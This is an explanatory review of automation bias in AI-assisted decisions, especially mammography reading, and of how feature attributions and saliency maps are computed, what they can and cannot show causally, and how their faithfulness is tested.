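# Over-trust in after-the-fact AI explanations and automation bias in deployment

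## Explanations, trust and automation bias: the basic ideas

Many AI systems advise a person, who then makes the decision. A bank's model scores a loan application, and a loan officer approves or refuses it. An image model classifies a mass in the breast, and a radiologist decides whether to order a biopsy. The calculations inside such models are usually too large for anyone to follow, so developers often attach an explanation, such as a coloured image, a list of weighted factors or a paragraph of reasons. Researchers in explainable AI study how to make these explanations. An older line of research, on automation bias, examines how seeing a machine's answer first affects human judgement.

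*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* describes a typical case. The researchers collected 200 mammograms, each with one suspicious mass and a biopsy result, and ran a neural network on them. Along with the network's predictions, they tested a figure for its certainty and a heat map that coloured each pixel by its contribution to the prediction. Suppose a radiologist sees the word "malignant", a certainty of 90 per cent and a red patch over the edge of the mass. The radiologist has to decide how much weight to give the classification, and the red patch seems relevant to that decision.

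### Kinds of explanation

The heat map is a post-hoc explanation, which means it explains an AI output after the model has been trained or has given its answer, and is separate from the computation that produced the answer. The alternative is a model simple enough to read directly. A small decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions (is the margin irregular? is the patient over 50?), and a reader can trace the path from the inputs to the answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives generalised additive models as another example. These add up a separate contribution from each input, so a reader can inspect the contributions one at a time.

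A decision tree's explanation is the computation itself, but a post-hoc explanation can differ from the computation it describes. Researchers therefore distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, and there are tests for it. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is faithful.

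For the breast mass, the main kinds of post-hoc explanation would look like this:

- A *feature attribution* gives each input feature a score for its contribution to the output, such as a high score for an irregular margin and a low one for age. SHAP and LIME are two common methods.
- A *saliency map* is a feature attribution for an image or a text, in the form of a heat map or highlighting.
- *Similar examples* are past cases that resemble the present one, such as earlier masses with their biopsy results.
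- A *counterfactual* is a change to the input that would have changed the answer: with a smooth margin, the network would have classified the mass as benign.
- A *text rationale* is a written justification of the answer, usually from a language model.

### Trust, reliance and warranted trust

Trust is an attitude towards a system, and reliance is the behaviour of following its advice. A questionnaire can measure trust, but measuring reliance requires observing decisions. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that trust and reliance can diverge. A person may have to rely on a system despite having little trust in it, or may report high trust merely because the system tends to agree with them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes a similar distinction, treating trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another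 party.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) makes the user's vulnerability central to trust in AI. By its definition, trust exists only where the user sees a risk, meaning a possible outcome the user does not want. A loan officer who uses an AI credit score risks lending to someone who later defaults. A volunteer who labels easy sentences in an experiment, and already knows the answers, risks nothing, so asking that volunteer "do you trust the model?" does not measure trust. Users also trust a model to do something in particular, such as classify images correctly or not discriminate by race, which the paper calls a contract. A radiologist might trust a network with large masses but not with faint calcifications.

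Trust is warranted, on this account, when it results from the model's real ability to keep the contract. Jacovi and colleagues illustrate this with a polished interface. Projects with large budgets tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so a user who trusts a system for its looks will often be right. But that trust is unwarranted, because it would stay the same if the developers made the model worse behind the same interface, whereas trust based on the model's performance would fall. A user can therefore have unwarranted trust in an excellent model, and this causes no problems until the model is given cases it handles badly.

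To test how much of users' trust in a model is warranted, an experimenter can measure their trust, change the model's quality, and measure trust again. The change might involve damaging the model or replacing it with a source that is always right. The size of the resulting change in trust indicates how much of the trust was warranted. In practice, the test works only if errors come to light, and a tumour missed in cancer screening may not be discovered for years.

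Jacovi and colleagues name two sources of warranted trust. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, such as its record on test cases similar to those it will handle in use. Intrinsic trust comes from the model's reasoning, when the user understands how the model actually reached its answer and finds that this matches good reasoning on the task. A post-hoc explanation is meant to support intrinsic trust, but it can do so only if it is faithful and the reader knows enough to judge it. Even a decision tree gives a layperson no intrinsic trust in a diagnosis if they don't know which questions a doctor should ask.

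### The four outcomes of advice

When an AI system gives a person an answer, the answer is either right or wrong, and the person either follows or rejects it, so there are four outcomes.

| | Person follows the AI | Person rejects the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection, and error recovery if the person also finds the right answer |

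Over-reliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. The lower right cell needs its extra condition because a person can reject a wrong AI answer and then choose a different wrong one. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, therefore count error recovery only when the participant rejected the AI's wrong answer and selected the correct one. They divide this count by the number of wrong AI answers, not the total number of cases.

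The choice of denominator matters a lot. Suppose an AI system classifies 100 mammograms as cancer or no cancer, and gets 80 right and 20 wrong. Two readers each agree with it 80 times.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right (of 80) | 78 | 60 |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (of 20) | 2 | 20 |
| Total agreement with the AI (of 100) | 80 | 80 |
| Error recovery (of 20) | 18 | 0 |
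| Correct final answers (of 100) | 96 | 60 |

Readers A and B agreed with the AI equally often, even though Reader A caught nearly every error and Reader B caught none. Accuracy alone can also mislead. A third reader who accepted every answer without looking at the images would be correct 80 times, perhaps more often than when working unaided, but would have an over-reliance rate of 100 per cent. Raees and Papangelis found that eight of their 22 experiments reported how often people agreed with the AI, which alone cannot show whether the reliance was appropriate.

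The table does not record what the person thought before seeing the advice. A radiologist who had already misread the image, and then saw the same misreading from the AI, counts as over-reliant although the advice changed nothing. For this reason, in most of the experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, participants give an answer, see the AI's answer, and can then revise their own. Researchers can then look only at the disagreements and count how often people switched when they began wrong and the AI was right, and how often they kept their answer when they began right and the AI was wrong. This design is somewhat less realistic, since a professional who must commit to an answer beforehand may think harder than one who sees the AI's answer at once.

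### Automation bias

Over-reliance is an outcome, and automation bias is one possible cause of it. Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated recommendation replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation and later documented it in clinical decision support, as Sánchez recounts. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person overlooks something because the system did not flag it. For mammography, AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* defines an error of commission as diagnosing a normal image as malignant, and an error of omission as diagnosing a malignant image as normal.

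*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an example of commission errors. Nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, with and without AI marks. When the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

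Errors of omission are harder to notice because nothing appears on the screen. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening programme interpreted 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI product. On the 14 cancers the product missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71 to 39 per cent. Eye-tracking showed slightly fewer fixations on those images, which fits the idea that people search less when no mark prompts them. But the same readers improved on the product's 14 false alarms, correctly clearing 39 per cent, compared with 21 per cent unaided. A general reluctance to call cancer at the second reading could produce both changes, so deference to the AI may not fully explain the fall in sensitivity.

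The best-known measurement of automation bias in mammography comes from Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The researchers had in fact set the suggestions themselves. All of the first ten were correct, which built up the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly depended heavily on the suggestion:

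| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the very experienced group, with more than 15 years of practice on average, still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high on the scale. The figures compare readings made with right suggestions to those made with wrong ones, not to unaided readings, so they do not show how many of the 12 cases the radiologists would have misjudged without a suggestion. The radiologists also saw more than the suggestion itself. An image of the interface in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America, shows a heat map that the user could switch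 off.

Other experiments do show the effect without a heat map. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 trainee radiologists read written case descriptions with an AI estimate of cancer risk and the accompanying interpretation. Early-stage trainees chose the right management in 77.3 per cent of cases when the estimate was sound and in 45.3 per cent when it was misleading. Advanced trainees' accuracy barely changed, from 90.7 to 89.3 per cent. Different trainees saw the two versions of each case, so harder cases cannot explain the gap. In a Milan study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists saw AI advice before forming their own view. The researchers had shifted some of the advice by one category. Without heat maps, the radiologists followed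 the altered advice in 65 of 180 cases, or 36.1 per cent.

The evidence that automation bias exists seems good, but its size in ordinary practice remains uncertain. In their experiments, Dratsch and colleagues and the Milan team both made about 30 per cent of the advice wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and no patient's care depended on the answers. People also defer to human advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same bad advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. And AI advice can help overall despite automation bias. In a Swedish screening trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading.

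### Explanations as a cure or a further cause

Explanations seem like a natural remedy. If the red patch in the opening case lay over a fold of skin instead of the mass, the radiologist would have a reason to reject the AI's answer. Jacovi and colleagues say an explanation should increase trust in a model that deserves it and distrust in one that does not. Thomas Dratsch, speaking to RSNA about the mammography results, listed teaching users about a system's reasoning process among the possible safeguards.

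An explanation may make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, describe two ways this could happen. A heat map for a wrong answer may direct the radiologist's attention to the wrong part of the image. The mere presence of something technical and elaborate may also make the suggestion seem sound, so that people follow it without checking. Similarly, a language model can write fluent reasons for a wrong answer, and Cohen and colleagues warn that such reasons may hide the error.

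Experiments support both views. Heat maps roughly halved the rate at which the Milan radiologists followed altered advice, but Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no significant difference in errors between radiologists with and without explanations. Much depends on whether the reader can tell the explanation of a wrong answer from the explanation of a right one. A radiologist who sees a red patch over a skin fold has reason to doubt the classification. If the patch is over the mass, the classification may be right or wrong, and the radiologist has to judge the mass itself to know which.

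## How feature scores and heat maps are computed, and why they do not show causes

A radiologist who sees a red patch over a breast mass will probably think that something in the mass made the network answer "malignant". Whether that is correct depends on how the software produced the patch. The common methods remove or alter part of the input, or estimate the effect of a slight alteration, and record how the model's output changes. They differ in what they substitute for the missing part and in how they combine the results, and both choices affect what a reader can conclude.

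### Shapley values

In a made-up example, a clinic weighs its patients with their clothes on. A model takes the scale reading and the weight of the clothing as inputs and subtracts the clothing from the reading to get the exact body weight. The average reading is 73 kg and the average clothing weight is 3 kg, so the average output is 70 kg. One patient has a reading of 85 kg and 5 kg of clothing, so the output is 80 kg. This is 10 kg above the average, and a feature attribution has to divide that 10 kg between the two inputs.

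Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. To compute them for a model, an analyst reveals the inputs one at a time, keeps any hidden input at its average, and records how much the output changes at each step.

- *Reading first.* The output goes from 70 to 85 − 3 = 82, a change of +12. Revealing the clothing then brings it to 80, a change of −2.
- *Clothing first.* The output goes from 70 to 73 − 5 = 68, a change of −2. Revealing the reading then brings it to 80, a change of +12.

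Averaging over the two orders gives +12 for the reading and −2 for the clothing, which add up to the 10 kg. The order makes no difference here because the model only subtracts, but it matters when inputs interact. If a model raises an alarm only when a patient has both a fever and a cough, whichever symptom is second in the order gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives each symptom half.

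For a model with n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ w(S) × ( v(S and i) − v(S) ), where w(S) = s! (n − s − 1)! / n!

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and s is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The weight w(S) is the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With 20 features, there are more than half a million sets for each feature, so in practice software estimates the values.

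Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known family of such estimates, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They proved that among additive scores, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores and a base value sum exactly to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They also give a shortcut for models that are weighted sums of independent features. Each score is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. For the clinic, the scores are 1 × (85 − 73) = +12 and −1 × (5 − 3) = −2.

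However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof guarantees unique scores only after somebody has chosen v, which means deciding what stands in for a feature whose value is hidden. One option, the marginal version, uses values from the whole dataset, while another, the conditional version, uses only values that tend to occur with the known features. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional version but approximated it with the marginal one, which is easier to compute.

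The choice between the conditional and marginal versions can determine whether a feature the model never uses gets a score. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give an example with two features, A and B, which are always equal and can be 0 or 1. The model's output is A. When both features are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. The conditional version gives A and B a score of 0.25 each, even though the model ignores B, because knowing either feature is enough to predict the output. The marginal version gives A the whole 0.5 and B nothing. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal version, which Lundberg and Lee treated as an approximation, is the right one for explaining a model.

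### LIME's local fit

LIME takes a different route and imitates the model near a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure, which for a text goes as follows:

1. Represent the text by which words are present.
2. Make several thousand copies, each with a random selection of words deleted.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
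4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks quickly as the copy becomes less like the original.
5. Fit a simple weighted sum to these outputs, using only a handful of words.

The weights in that sum are the explanation. In the LIME paper's example, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists "sneeze" and "headache" as supporting the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. For images, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels and greys out patches instead of deleting words.

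The method needs no access to the model's interior, but its imitation of the model can be poor. If the model's behaviour is strongly nonlinear even close to the case in question, no weighted sum will match it, though one can measure the error and show it to the user. The chosen parts may also be the wrong ones. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No list of patches could explain that label, because the tone covers the whole image.

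LIME and SHAP are closely related. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values when the altered copies are weighted in one particular way. LIME's usual weighting is chosen by judgement and does not produce Shapley values.

### Heat maps from gradients and from covering

For image networks a common method is Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*. A convolutional network passes an image through layers of pattern detectors. Each detector in the last such layer produces a coarse grid, 14 by 14 cells in the networks the authors mention, with high values where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for a class, say "malignant", would rise if each cell's value rose slightly. It averages these slopes over the grid to get one weight per detector, then adds up all the grids using those weights:

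heat map = positive part of Σ (weight of detector k × grid of detector k)

Software then stretches the result over the original image. The patch is blurry because it comes from fewer than 200 cells, so its edge doesn't trace anything precisely. A radiologist also can't use the map to tell regions that counted against "malignant" from regions that made no difference, because the last step sets negative values to zero.

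Occlusion is slower but easier to understand. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the network's probability for the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if a ball was still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball". Selvaraju and colleagues report that Grad-CAM maps look very similar to occlusion maps and take far less computing.

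### Three causal questions

People who ask why a model gave an answer may want to know any of three things, and the clinic's scale helps to distinguish them.

| Question | In the clinic | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| *World:* what causes the outcome? | What makes a person heavier? | Experiments, or data combined with causal knowledge |
| *Input:* what change of input would change the output? | What if someone typed in 7 kg of clothing instead of 5? | Marginal Shapley values, LIME, occlusion; Grad-CAM roughly |
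| *Internal:* which computation produced the output? | Does the program subtract, or look the answer up in a table? | Study of the model's internal parts |

Janzing and colleagues point out that a model's inputs cause its output, in the plain sense that changing the inputs changes the output. Marginal Shapley values average the results of such changes, so they describe interventions on the model. Critics often say that feature attributions are not causal, and *Causality in Explainable AI*, a post from the British healthcare AI research hub CHAI, says that SHAP and LIME should not be interpreted causally. That is too sweeping if it refers to how inputs affect the model's output. The post contrasts SHAP and LIME with ReX, a tool that finds parts of an image that are sufficient for the model to give its classification. Marginal Shapley values don't identify a sufficient set of features.

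Feature scores describe changes to the model's inputs, not interventions on the world. If the patient puts on a coat that is 2 kg heavier, the reading rises to 87 and the clothing to 7, and the output is still 80. If a clerk types in 7 kg for clothing and leaves the reading at 85, the output falls to 78. The score of −2 for clothing corresponds to the clerk's change. CHAI gives a clinical example of the same confusion, in which a tool names low blood pressure as the leading factor in a sepsis warning and the clinician reads this as an account of the disease. In another of its examples, a network correctly detected a brain tumour, but ReX showed that it had relied on the patient's eyeball, which caused the classification but played no part in causing the tumour.

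Shapley values cannot show how a model computes its output. Two programs that always give the same outputs get the same scores, even if one subtracts and the other looks up the answer in a table. Grad-CAM does use the network's internals, but it shows only a location, not what the detectors responded to there. Zeiler and Fergus found that, in a photograph of a car, the most active detector responded to lettering on the bodywork, although the classification depended most on the wheel.

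### Suppressors and colliders

The scores of +12 and −2 correctly describe the model, but a reader who sees −2 next to "clothing: 5 kg" may conclude that heavy clothing goes with low body weight. If heavy and light people in this clinic dress alike, that conclusion is false, because clothing alone is then useless for guessing anyone's body weight.

The model uses clothing weight only to correct the reading. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. It carries no information about the outcome by itself, but it improves predictions by removing noise from another input that does. The reading is a collider, a variable with two separate causes, here body weight and clothing. Holding a collider fixed creates an association between its causes. Among patients whose reading is exactly 85 kg, those with 5 kg of clothing weigh 80 kg and those with 2 kg weigh 83 kg, so within that group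 heavier clothing goes with a lighter body. The model's negative coefficient for clothing reflects this relation, which does not hold across all the clinic's patients.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model will use age to adjust the pressure reading, and an attribution will then list age as important. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example for sex, in which a blood marker has a different baseline in men and women but the disease is equally common in both. A clinician who sees sex listed as important could easily conclude that it is a risk factor. An auditor might conclude that the model discriminates, when it uses sex only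 to remove a difference that would otherwise distort the result.

Even with a model as simple as the clinic's, a single subtraction that anybody can inspect, readers can mistake the weights of +1 and −1 for causes, just as they can with the Shapley scores.

### How many methods credit a suppressor

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived mathematically how popular methods behave in such a case. Their problem has the same structure as the clinic's scale. One feature contains the signal plus noise, the other contains only related noise, and the best possible classifier must use both. Gradients, LIME, integrated gradients (which add up a model's slopes along a path from a blank input to the actual one) and both versions of SHAP all gave the noise feature a nonzero score. They also constructed cases in which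 the noise feature had more than twice the weight of the informative one, so looking only at the highest-scoring features does not reliably exclude noise.

The conditional version of SHAP also gives a misleading clothing score for the clinic's patient. If clothing varies much less than body weight, a reading of 85 kg by itself suggests a body weight of about 82 kg, and clothing by itself suggests the average of 70 kg. Averaging over the two orders gives about +11 for the reading and −1 for the clothing, which is half the size of the earlier clothing score.

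Counterfactuals have the same problem in a more practical form. Suppose the patient asks for the smallest input change that would lower the output to 78. The answer is to lower the reading by 1 kg and raise the clothing by 1 kg, which correctly describes the model but is absurd as advice on losing weight. Haufe and colleagues warn that a bank or an intensive care unit could make this mistake if it uses such suggestions to decide what to change in a person's life.

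Some methods did give the suppressor a score of zero. One of these, Pattern, scores each feature by how it varies with the model's output across the dataset. Clothing does not vary with body weight, so it scores zero. The successful methods all used the statistics of the data as well as the model.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues tested this on 100 artificial datasets of 8-by-8-pixel images. They placed the class signal in the left half of the image and a strong distractor in the two upper corners, so any importance assigned to the right half was a mistake. LIME's maps separated the informative pixels from the others only a little better than chance, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. SHAP did moderately well, and Pattern was close to perfect when the signal was strong. The problems were linear and designed to contain a suppressor, so the results show that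 the error occurs but give little indication of how often it occurs in hospital or bank data.

Haufe and colleagues list eleven methods and measures that assign importance to suppressor variables. They propose a minimum requirement, the *statistical association property*, under which a feature should get a nonzero score only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. They also want developers to reverse their usual order of work and start by finding out what a particular user needs to know, then define that as a formal problem, and only then design a method and test it on data where the right answer is known.

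The call to state the problem is hard to dispute, but the requirement suits only some problems. In the clinic, it would force the clothing's score to zero, even though typing in a different clothing weight changes the output. Zero is the right answer for a doctor who asks which measurements are related to body weight but the wrong one for an engineer who asks which inputs the program depends on, so no single set of scores can serve both.

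### Watermarks that stand out

Suppressors at least affect the model, but *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether heat maps also highlight things simply because they stand out in the picture. Networks were trained to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures, so it was a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it was no clue. In the third, none of the training pictures had a watermark.

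The networks learned different things. Those trained with the watermark as a clue scored 92 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, but fell to 79 on pictures where the clue no longer worked. Those trained with the uninformative watermark scored about 89 on both kinds of picture.

The heat maps hardly reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues tried five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and a version of SHAP for neural networks. In all three conditions, the watermarked area got about twice the importance of the average pixel when a watermark was present, and about the average when it was not. The watermark's presence explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in the area's importance, while whether it had been a clue or noise in training explained 2 or 3 per cent.

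Part of the reason may be that integrated gradients multiply a slope by the pixel's distance from a baseline, commonly a black image, so bright pixels, which have large values, tend to get large scores. When the researchers reversed the coding so that dark pixels had the large values, the networks performed about as well as before, but some methods now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without the watermark.

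The comparison with networks that had never seen a watermark is weaker evidence against the maps than it seems. Those networks did somewhat worse on watermarked pictures, so the watermark did affect their output, and a high score for it may be accurate. The comparison between clue and noise is stronger evidence, but even there the researchers ignored the sign of the scores. A map that separated evidence for "dog" from evidence against it might have distinguished the networks better. The researchers also used only one type of network and default settings, and did not test Grad-CAM, LIME or occlusion. Other researchers have directly tested whether a map depends on the trained model at all, for instance by scrambling the model's weights.

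### Adding causal context to Shapley values

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, try to correct the scores using causal knowledge. Their main example is a blood glucose test for diabetes on a patient who ate breakfast despite being told not to. Diabetes and the carbohydrates in the breakfast both raise the glucose level, which makes glucose a collider. Ordinary Shapley values, calculated here for predicting diabetes from the data, give a large breakfast a negative score, as if eating it made diabetes less likely. The score is negative because a large breakfast explains a high glucose level, leaving less reason to suspect diabetes.

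Causal context Shapley keeps the averaging in the formula but changes how it treats the features already revealed. The ordinary calculation treats high glucose as something *observed*, then measures what the breakfast adds. The new one treats glucose as if an outside intervention had *set* it to that level. Glucose set this way is no longer evidence about breakfast or diabetes, so the false link between them never arises and the breakfast gets a score of zero. The information about breakfast still counts, but towards the score for glucose, which is easier to interpret once one knows what the patient ate.

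In the clinic, forcing the scale to display 85 would give no information about the patient's body, and the clothing would get zero in both orders. Under the same assumptions as before, the reading would get about +11, which is more than the 10 kg to be explained. The new scores therefore need not add up to the output. The old scores did, which was one of their main attractions. The new scores also describe how the features relate to the outcome, whereas the old ones described what a particular model does with its inputs.

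In a second artificial example, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective against diabetes, and the new method reversed this. The corrections were smaller on real measurements of eight proteins. However, the method requires a diagram of what causes what, and assumes that the diagram leaves out no hidden common causes. It also requires fitting two models for each feature in each context, which quickly becomes impractical. The method doesn't apply to images, because a given pixel has no fixed meaning from one picture to the next, so it can't yet help with the heat map over the breast mass.

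### Debugging, and what a repair has to know

Defenders of feature attribution can reply that developers mostly want to find faults in models, and that these methods have found some. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right 94 per cent of the time on test data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. Test accuracy alone would not have revealed this fault, but once it was found the remedy was obvious.

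The reply is a good one for that case, because a developer who asks which inputs a model uses is asking the input question, which these methods address, and can follow up a suspicious answer. But LIME's list only pointed to the word "Posting", and the follow-up count of 99 per cent established that the word was a false clue. In a well-known earlier success, a heat map drew attention to a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. That success looks weaker after the experiments by Clark and colleagues, since the map might have highlighted the watermark even if it had been useless to the model.

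Finding a suspicious feature also doesn't tell the developer what to do about it. That depends on the feature's role in the world.

| Role of the feature | Example | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Cause or effect of the outcome | A lesion visible on a scan | The model loses real evidence |
| False clue that may not last | "Posting" in the newsgroup messages | Test accuracy may fall, but the model does better on new data |
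| Clue from a lasting shared cause | A brain abnormality with the same genetic origin as the symptoms | The model loses a useful sign |
| Suppressor | Clothing on the scale | Errors increase |

Haufe and colleagues recommend checking the data for whether each feature is associated with the outcome by itself, as well as whether the model uses it. A feature the model uses but that has no such association is a candidate suppressor. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that this check can mislead because some features matter only in combination. For example, when two switches control one staircase lamp, the position of either switch alone may give no information about whether the lamp is on, even though the two positions together determine it.

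A developer usually cannot tell from one hospital's or one newsgroup's data which way causation runs, or whether a clue will still hold elsewhere. The developer has to ask people who know how the measurements came about, for example who puts watermarks on pictures, why blood pressure rises with age, or whether the patients had eaten. If a developer at the clinic deletes the clothing column, reasonably thinking that clothes have nothing to do with body weight, a correct estimate of 80 kg will become about 82 kg.

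## Whether an explanation reflects what the model did

A developer can check the scores for the clinic's scale by hand, because the program is a single subtraction. Nobody can check a heat map for a mammogram classifier this way, because nobody already knows which parts of the image the network used. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, by changing the image or the network in a way that should matter and checking whether the output or the map responds as expected.

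### Hiding the marked pixels

In one kind of test, the tester hides the highest-scoring pixels, a few at a time, and records how quickly the network's output falls. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the reverse, called the insertion test, in which the tester starts from a blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. If the map is faithful, the output should rise quickly.

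A mammogram with holes in it is unlike anything in the network's training data, so the output may fall just because the image is strange. The remove-and-retrain test, which *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) applies, avoids this problem. The tester removes the highest-scoring pixels from all the training images, trains a new network on what is left, and checks how much accuracy drops. But the new network may learn to use other evidence. If the first network relied on the margin of the mass and the second can use calcifications instead, accuracy will hardly drop, even though the first network's map was right.

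Tests of this kind also give higher scores to maps that credit suppressors. Haufe and colleagues list pixel flipping, a version of the hiding test, among the methods and measures that credit suppressors. In the clinic, changing the clothing entry changes the model's output, so a method that gives clothing a high score does well on the test.

### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, changed the network instead. They had noticed that some saliency maps look very similar to the output of an edge detector, a standard program that outlines the objects in a photograph without using a trained network. If a saliency method does much the same thing, its maps may look sensible but contain no information about the network.

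They proposed two tests:

- *Scrambled weights.* The weights are the numbers that a network learns in training. The researchers replaced them with random numbers, one layer after another from the output end, and compared each new map with the original.
- *Scrambled labels.* The researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

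A method that depends on what the network has learned should give a very different map in both tests.

| Method | What it computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | How much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | A coarse map from the last layer of pattern detectors | Passed |
| Guided Backprop | The gradient, with negative values dropped at each layer | Failed |
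| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by Guided Backprop | Failed |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Slopes multiplied by pixel values | Mixed |

Guided Backprop produces sharp, attractive maps that stayed almost the same however much of the network the researchers randomized. The mixed results are just as worrying for anyone who judges maps by eye. With integrated gradients, a bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the pattern of positive and negative scores had broken down. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the image remains visible in the map even when the gradients are noise.

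### Objections to the scrambling tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that some of the failures came from the choice of images. The 2018 experiments used images with one main object, such as a handwritten digit on an empty background. Even an untrained network responds mostly to the digit, because the background is empty, and a correct map of the trained network would also show the digit. The maps of the two networks may therefore match even if the method has no fault.

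Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the correct map for a trained network would differ from the map for an untrained one. In one task, each image contained two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop marked both photographs for the untrained network and only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed the test, as did the plain gradient. They concluded that the test may be too easy to pass to tell good methods from bad, not that Guided Backprop is a good method.

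Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. The first is that noise raises an explanation's score on the test. A map of random dots looks completely different every time, so it scores very well even though it explains nothing. Plain gradients are rather noisy, which may partly explain why they did well.

The second is that scrambling from the output end leaves the early layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, later layers can't either. A faithful map should then leave the lake blank both before and after scrambling, so some similarity between the maps is correct. Binder and colleagues also ran hiding tests on the same methods, and Guided Backprop clearly beat the plain gradient, which reverses the 2018 ranking.

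The result of the scrambling test also depends on how similarity is measured. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), after the researchers scrambled the last layers, two measures gave similarities of about 0.99 and 1.00 for one method's maps. A third measure, SSIM, gave roughly 0.45 to 0.56 for the same maps. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still uses the scrambling test but omits SSIM because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues.

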